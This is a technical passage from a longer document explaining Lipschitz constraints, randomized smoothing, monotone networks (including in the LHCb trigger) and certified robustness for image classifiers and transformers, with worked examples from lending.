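*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. It computes an upper limit on the difference between their outputs and splits the problem when the limit is too loose. If the calculation indicates a possible violation, running the network on the two inputs shows whether it is real.

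A proof of this kind can replace a Lipschitz constant. Suppose it shows that any two inputs in a convex region that are at most 0.1 apart have outputs that differ by at most 0.02. The line between two inputs one unit apart can be divided into ten steps of length 0.1, so their outputs differ by at most 0.2.

### Judging a network by a simpler surrogate

There is a tempting shortcut. An analyst trains a small decision tree s to imitate the network f, computes the tree's maximum deviation from the reference f₀ exactly, and treats the result as the network's. By the triangle inequality, at every input x,

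|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ |f(x) − s(x)| + |s(x) − f₀(x)|.

The network's maximum deviation is therefore at most the tree's maximum deviation plus the largest gap between the network and the tree anywhere in the region. Finding that gap means computing the network's maximum deviation with the tree as the reference model, which is the kind of problem the analyst was trying to avoid.

Ordinary explanation methods don't supply that maximum. They typically fit a simple model to the network's outputs at a set of sampled inputs and report how well the two agree on average. Suppose the tree deviates from the lender's old scoring rule by at most 0.15 and differs from the network by 0.02 on average. These add up to 0.17, but the network may still return 0.95 for an untested applicant to whom both the tree and the old rule give 0.10, which is a deviation of 0.85 from the old rule.

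The surrogate can still help find large deviations. The input where the tree deviates most is a sensible place to query the network, and the network's deviation there is a lower bound on its maximum deviation.

A linear model can be used to prove bounds on a network's output if a verifier bounds the gap between the two. LinearizeNN, one of the VNN-COMP test sets, is an example based on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its developers divided the input space into regions and gave each a linear model with a margin of error. A verifier must prove that the network's output stays within that margin at every point of the region. If it succeeds, an analyst can calculate the linear model's exact range over the region and widen that range by the margin to bound the network's output. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

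Dhurandhar, Wei and colleagues (2024) address the same problem for black-box models in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. Given an explanation for one input, they look for the largest ℓ∞ ball around that input in which the explanation meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum level of agreement with the model. They can only query the model, so their guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The triangle inequality argument requires a bound on the gap that holds for every input in the region, and a probabilistic guarantee can't rule out rare exceptions.

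## Making a model smooth, and what it costs

A developer can choose a network's Lipschitz constant while building it instead of estimating it afterwards. The usual method limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Developers can also average a finished model's output over random noise, or combine a limit on the slopes with a guarantee about their direction. Each method rules out some models, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

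### Constraining each layer

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. According to *LiST* (2026), designers of networks with provable guarantees have historically fixed the constant at exactly 1. Biases and ReLU already meet this limit, so only the weight matrices need to be constrained.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. If a layer multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 1, dividing by 3 leaves factors of 1 and ⅓. The layer no longer stretches anything, but it now shrinks the second direction. Ten such layers in a row would shrink that direction by a factor of about 59,000. The network's slopes still can't exceed 1, but they may be far below it.

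Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. They only rotate and reflect, so they leave the length of every vector unchanged. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the product of the layers' norms, a loose bound for ordinary networks, becomes meaningful when the layers are orthogonal.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some developers add a penalty to the training loss that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality. Training has to balance this penalty against accuracy, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal and the Lipschitz constant isn't guaranteed. Others compute each matrix from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, one such formula, the Cayley transform, turns any number a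 into a rotation by an angle of 2·arctan(a), so a = 1 gives a quarter turn. Training can change a freely and the layer remains a rotation. A third group changes the training algorithm so that each update moves the matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices.

ReLU further limits the functions that a constrained network can represent. An ordinary network can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x). Its two layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with a spectral norm of √2, so scaling both norms down to 1 halves the output. Although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no ReLU network whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 can represent it. The GroupSort activation avoids this problem by sorting small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. If the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns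 |x|.

ReLU also works if each layer subtracts a correction from its input, as in

x − τ · Wᵀ relu(Wx + b),

which has a constant of at most 1 when τ is at most 2/‖W‖². With one input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, this layer returns −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks built from such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output over a bounded region.

The software can still get the constant wrong. Programs usually estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and measuring how much the last step stretched it. For the matrix with factors 3 and 1, starting from the vector (0.1, 1), the first four estimates are 1.04, 1.29, 2.14 and 2.83, approaching 3 from below. A developer who stopped after the second step and divided by 1.29 would think the layer's constant was 1 when it was actually 2.3. Other methods approach the norm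 from above, so stopping early with them is safe.

Brau and colleagues also describe flaws that researchers found in the published code of GloRo, a well-known method for training certified classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

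### Averaging over random noise

Noise smoothing requires no access to the layers. Let f be any model whose output lies between 0 and 1. The smoothed model returns the average output over noisy copies of the input:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + σZ) ],

where Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per feature, and σ is the width of the noise. The smoothed model has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), however rough f is.

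To see why, choose a direction u of length 1. Moving x along u shifts the bell curve from which the noisy copies come. Differentiating that curve gives the slope of f̂ in the direction u:

E[ f(x + σZ) · (u·Z) ] / σ.

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest when f is 1 wherever u·Z is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The average then equals the mean of max(0, u·Z), which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, because u·Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing by σ gives the constant. A model that jumps from 0 to 1 has this slope at the jump after smoothing, so no smaller constant works for every f.

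With σ = 0.5, the constant is 0.80. Brau and colleagues give a stronger form of the result, which measures the output on the probit scale (the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution reaches that probability). On this scale the constant is 1/σ, and the bound is much tighter when the output is near 0 or 1. If the smoothed output is 0.01 at one input, then at a distance of σ it can be at most 0.41 under the simple bound and 0.09 under the probit bound.

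A lender that can only query a vendor's model has no proven Lipschitz constant for it, but can smooth the model and get one for the smoothed version. Smoothing also flattens narrow spikes that a search might miss. With one feature and σ = 0.5, a spike of height 0.9 and width 0.002 adds at most about 0.0014 to the smoothed output.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, though, so the lender has to use that model's outputs, which it can only estimate by sampling. With 10,000 queries per applicant, the standard error is at most 0.005, and any certificate based on the estimate holds with high probability, not certainty. Smoothing also blurs cutoffs that should be sharp. If the original model returns 0 for everyone above a debt limit and 1 for everyone below it, an applicant half a standard deviation above the limit gets 0.16 after smoothing.

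Averaging over nearby inputs does not remove every fault. If the vendor's model returns 0.95 throughout a wide area where it should return 0.10, the error stays almost unchanged. Near the edge of the input region, the noise also causes the average to include outputs for inputs outside the region, including impossible applicants. Adding normally distributed noise to the zeros and ones that encode a category makes little sense, so tables with many categories need a different kind of noise.

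### Monotone Lipschitz networks

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams combined a Lipschitz limit with monotonicity in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the construction in full. Start with a network g that has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ in ℓ1 distance. Each of its slopes then lies between −λ and λ. Let S be the set of features in which the output should rise, and add a linear term:

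f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of xᵢ over the features i in S).

The new term adds λ to the slope in each of these features, so those slopes lie between 0 and 2λ. The slopes in the other features still lie between −λ and λ. For a feature that should lower the output, such as debt in a mortgage model, the developer can reverse its sign first.

The construction needs ℓ1 distance because an ℓ1 constant limits each slope separately, while an ℓ2 constant limits them jointly. For the model to ignore two monotone features at some input, g would need a slope of −λ in both. That gradient has a length of √2·λ, which exceeds an ℓ2 limit of λ. Nolte and colleagues use GroupSort because g must be able to reach its steepest allowed slope for the model to have a slope near zero. They show that the resulting networks can approximate any monotone function within the Lipschitz limit.

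These limits come from the weights, not the training examples, so they hold for every input. Suppose λ is 0.5, the output is 1.2 at the edge of the data, and one monotone feature then rises by 3 units while the others stay fixed. The new output must lie between 1.2 and 4.2, whereas an unconstrained network could return almost anything. To illustrate this, Nolte and colleagues trained both kinds of network ten times on a noisy curve with one feature. Beyond the data, the unconstrained networks' outputs varied unpredictably, while the monotone networks' outputs never fell, even where noise near the edge made the curve appear to trend downward.

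The method was designed for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing heavy quarks. About 30 million proton crossings occur in the detector per second, and about 100,000 of them can be stored. Software called the trigger selects which to keep, and the rest are lost for good. One part, the topological trigger, searches for particles that contain a beauty quark. These typically travel about a centimetre before decaying, so two or three tracks that meet away from the collision point are a sign of one.

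An undiscovered long-lived particle might travel further than anything in the simulated training data, so physicists want the trigger to favour such outliers. An ordinary network can learn to reject them instead. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) describes a conventional network that learned to reject a region of high displacement and low momentum, including the genuine signals there. Monotone Lipschitz networks have replaced the boosted trees that this trigger used in earlier runs.

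*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the network for pairs of tracks, which has nine inputs, four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units, and about 4,900 parameters. Its score must rise with four of the inputs, which measure momentum and how far the tracks miss the collision point. The physicists chose the Lipschitz limit to suit the detector's resolution, so that a small calibration error can't change the score much. They also clip each input at five standard deviations from its mean. Moving an input further doesn't change the score, so the Lipschitz constant limits the network's whole output range.

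They tested this network on simulated decays of a type they had left out of training. It kept more of the far-travelling particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. Its efficiency still dropped at very large distances, because the distance travelled was not one of the four monotone inputs and other inputs can look like background there. Nolte and colleagues report that LHCb was using the algorithm to collect data in 2022, but the efficiency figures come from simulation, so they don't measure its performance on real collisions.

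### The slope that a task requires

Suppose two inputs lie a distance δ apart and a correct model must give them outputs that differ by Δ. The definition of the Lipschitz constant then requires

L ≥ Δ / δ.

Suppose a lender rejects every applicant with a debt-to-income ratio above 50 percent. If one standard deviation is 10 percentage points, ratios of 50.0 and 50.1 percent are 0.01 standard deviations apart. A model that returns 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second must have an L of at least 80. With an L of 1, the fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would take at least 8 percentage points, and the output would be wrong for many applicants in that range. The lender could instead apply the cutoff as a separate rule and use a smooth model on each side of it, which gives a piecewise Lipschitz function.

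As with the pig-farm records, two past applicants may have nearly identical records but opposite decisions, and a model that fits both decisions needs a very large L. A model that instead returns the probability of approval for such applicants may need only a small L.

### Bubeck and Sellke's theorem

Bubeck and Sellke made this precise in 2021, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider n training examples with d features and a family of models with p adjustable parameters, and make three main assumptions:

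- The outcomes contain noise. Even for a known input, the outcome varies around its average, with an average variance s² above zero.
- The inputs are spread out in d dimensions, in the sense that any function with Lipschitz constant L is within about L/√d of its average at nearly every input. Uniform points on a sphere of radius 1 satisfy this condition, which mathematicians call isoperimetry, and so do mixtures of such distributions.
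- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.

A model that predicted the true average for every input would have a mean squared error of about s². The theorem concerns models that do better than this on the training data, with an error of at most s² − ε. With high probability, every such model in the family has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

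ε · √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithms and treating the noise level as fixed.

The argument starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. For its training error to fall below s², its outputs must match the noise in the training outcomes, which can happen only by luck. Its outputs vary by only about L/√d, so averaging over n examples leaves a typical match of about L/√(nd). The chance that the match reaches ε is roughly e^(−ndε²/L²). A family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different models, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the theorem.

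With 100,000 past applications of 20 features each, nd is 2 million. A model with 100,000 parameters may be able to fit every outcome, but for constant ε the theorem then requires an L of at least order √20, or about 4.5. Bringing the order down to 1 takes at least 2 million parameters. The theorem shows only that a smaller model can't be both smooth and fitted to the noise, so a larger model won't necessarily be smooth. These figures use the theorem's scale, where inputs have a length of about 1. Measuring inputs in standard deviations makes distances √d times as long and L smaller by the same factor.

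For a linear model with 20 weights and an intercept, p = 21 and the formula gives an L of about 300. Small interpretable models can have a smaller L only because they don't fit the noise. Even when the linear form is correct, ordinary linear regression with 21 parameters and 100,000 examples lowers the training error below the noise level by an average of only p/n, or 0.02 percent. So ε is close to zero and the theorem requires almost no slope. A decision tree with one leaf per applicant does fit the noise, but its output jumps, so it has no finite L. The theorem therefore supports stopping before the point where accuracy levels off but the deviation keeps growing, as it did for Wei and colleagues' larger trees.

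### Whether smoothness and accuracy conflict

Neither limit shows that an accurate classifier has to be steep. Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that an image classifier can be accurate without being steep. They measured the distances between differently labelled images in four datasets. Apart from a few anomalies, even the closest pairs were separated by more than twice the size of the changes used in standard robustness tests.

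Suppose images of two classes are always at least 2r apart, and a score is +1 on every image of one class and −1 on every image of the other. Between the classes, the score changes by 2 over a distance of at least 2r, so 1/r is a valid constant on these images. The envelope construction extends the score to all other inputs with the same constant. A classifier that uses the sign of this score labels every image correctly and keeps the same label within a distance r of that image. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from the training methods.

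*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) recounts a related point made by Béthune and colleagues in 2022. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a classifier with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions. A small constant alone therefore can't reduce accuracy. But the division also shrinks the top score's lead over the others by a factor of L, so the decisions are no more robust.

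This reply is about decisions, but the maximum deviation measures how much the outputs change. If a mortgage model's log-odds are correct, dividing them by 10 still ranks the applicants in the same order, but turns a 99 percent chance of approval into a 61 percent one. A lender who uses the probabilities can't make the model smoother this way without making those probabilities wrong.

Newhouse and colleagues give a small example in which a network with a much lower bound was about as accurate as one with a higher bound. They trained two plain networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One had a proven bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45 percent of the photographs correctly, which is a poor result for CIFAR-10. When the researchers attacked the images with small changes, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy.

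### The largest constrained image classifiers

As in the aircraft example, the top score's lead over the next highest determines how far an input can move before the decision can change. For a network with an ℓ2 constant of L, this certified radius is the lead divided by √2·L, because the lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the other rises by the same amount. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. This share is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while testing with attacks gives an upper limit. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves only that a decision is stable, so a wrong decision can also be certified.

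The largest such classifiers published so far appear to be those of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. They keep the weight matrices orthogonal during training and replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the image's features, which preserve length exactly. The networks have up to 2 billion parameters and a constant of 1. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues compare them with earlier constrained networks:

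| Network | Parameters | Target radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

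Unconstrained ImageNet classifiers have long exceeded 80 percent ordinary accuracy, so a wide gap remains. The gap seems to depend on how large a lead between scores the developer asks for, and not only on the constant. The two 2-billion-parameter networks both have a constant of 1, but the one trained for the larger radius, which requires a larger lead, has ordinary accuracy 16 points lower.

The certified radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image to change evenly by less than a tenth of a level. Over the whole space of such images, a constant of 1 limits very little, because a score could in principle change by about 194 between uniform grey and the image furthest from it.

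The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the remaining gap comes at least partly from training rather than from a limit of smooth functions. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their network from 64 to 256 million parameters, ordinary accuracy rose from 81.5 to 85.0 percent, but certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3 percent, a drop they attribute to overfitting. With synthetic training images and 512 million parameters, ordinary accuracy was 92.7 percent and certified accuracy was 55.8 percent. The constant was 1 throughout, so it didn't prevent the higher accuracy.

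More data will probably not close the gap soon. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy. Size alone has also brought modest gains on ImageNet. The 2-billion-parameter network, trained without synthetic images, has only half a point more certified accuracy than BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with synthetic images. Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate, smooth classifier exists for well-separated images, but no known training method comes close to finding one on ImageNet.

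### Lipschitz-bounded transformers

Transformers need more changes, since self-attention has no global constant and residual connections add each block's output to its input. If a block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such steps give a bound of about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average of the input and the block's output, which keeps the constant at 1 if the block's is 1. They also rescale the attention comparisons, remove layer normalisation and limit the spectral norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

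The constraint did little harm on a small task. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 reached a lower error than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The cost was much larger for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Here accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text:

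| Model | Proven bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms limited to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ has no practical use, but it doesn't show that the model is that steep. Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound layer by layer, so it can be far too high for the same reason as the product of norms. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which suggests that the bound is indeed far too high. Small values on one batch don't prove that the constant is small, though. It could be many orders of magnitude below the bound, but nobody knows how many. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter methods of bounding the constant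 to future work.

The experiment therefore shows how much requiring a bound that this method can prove reduces performance. Smoothness itself may reduce it much less. Next-token prediction may also need some steep changes, because replacing one word, such as "not", can change which continuations are likely. The Δ/δ limit applies to such pairs of texts, but its size depends on how far apart the model places the two words.

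In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) build attention layers that subtract a correction from their input, like the ReLU layers above. If the surrounding text is fixed and its token vectors are bounded, the output for one token has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to that token's own vector. When the surrounding text changes, the constant is finite but can be larger than 1. They prove that such transformers can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same kind of limits. As with Yang and colleagues' classifier, the proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
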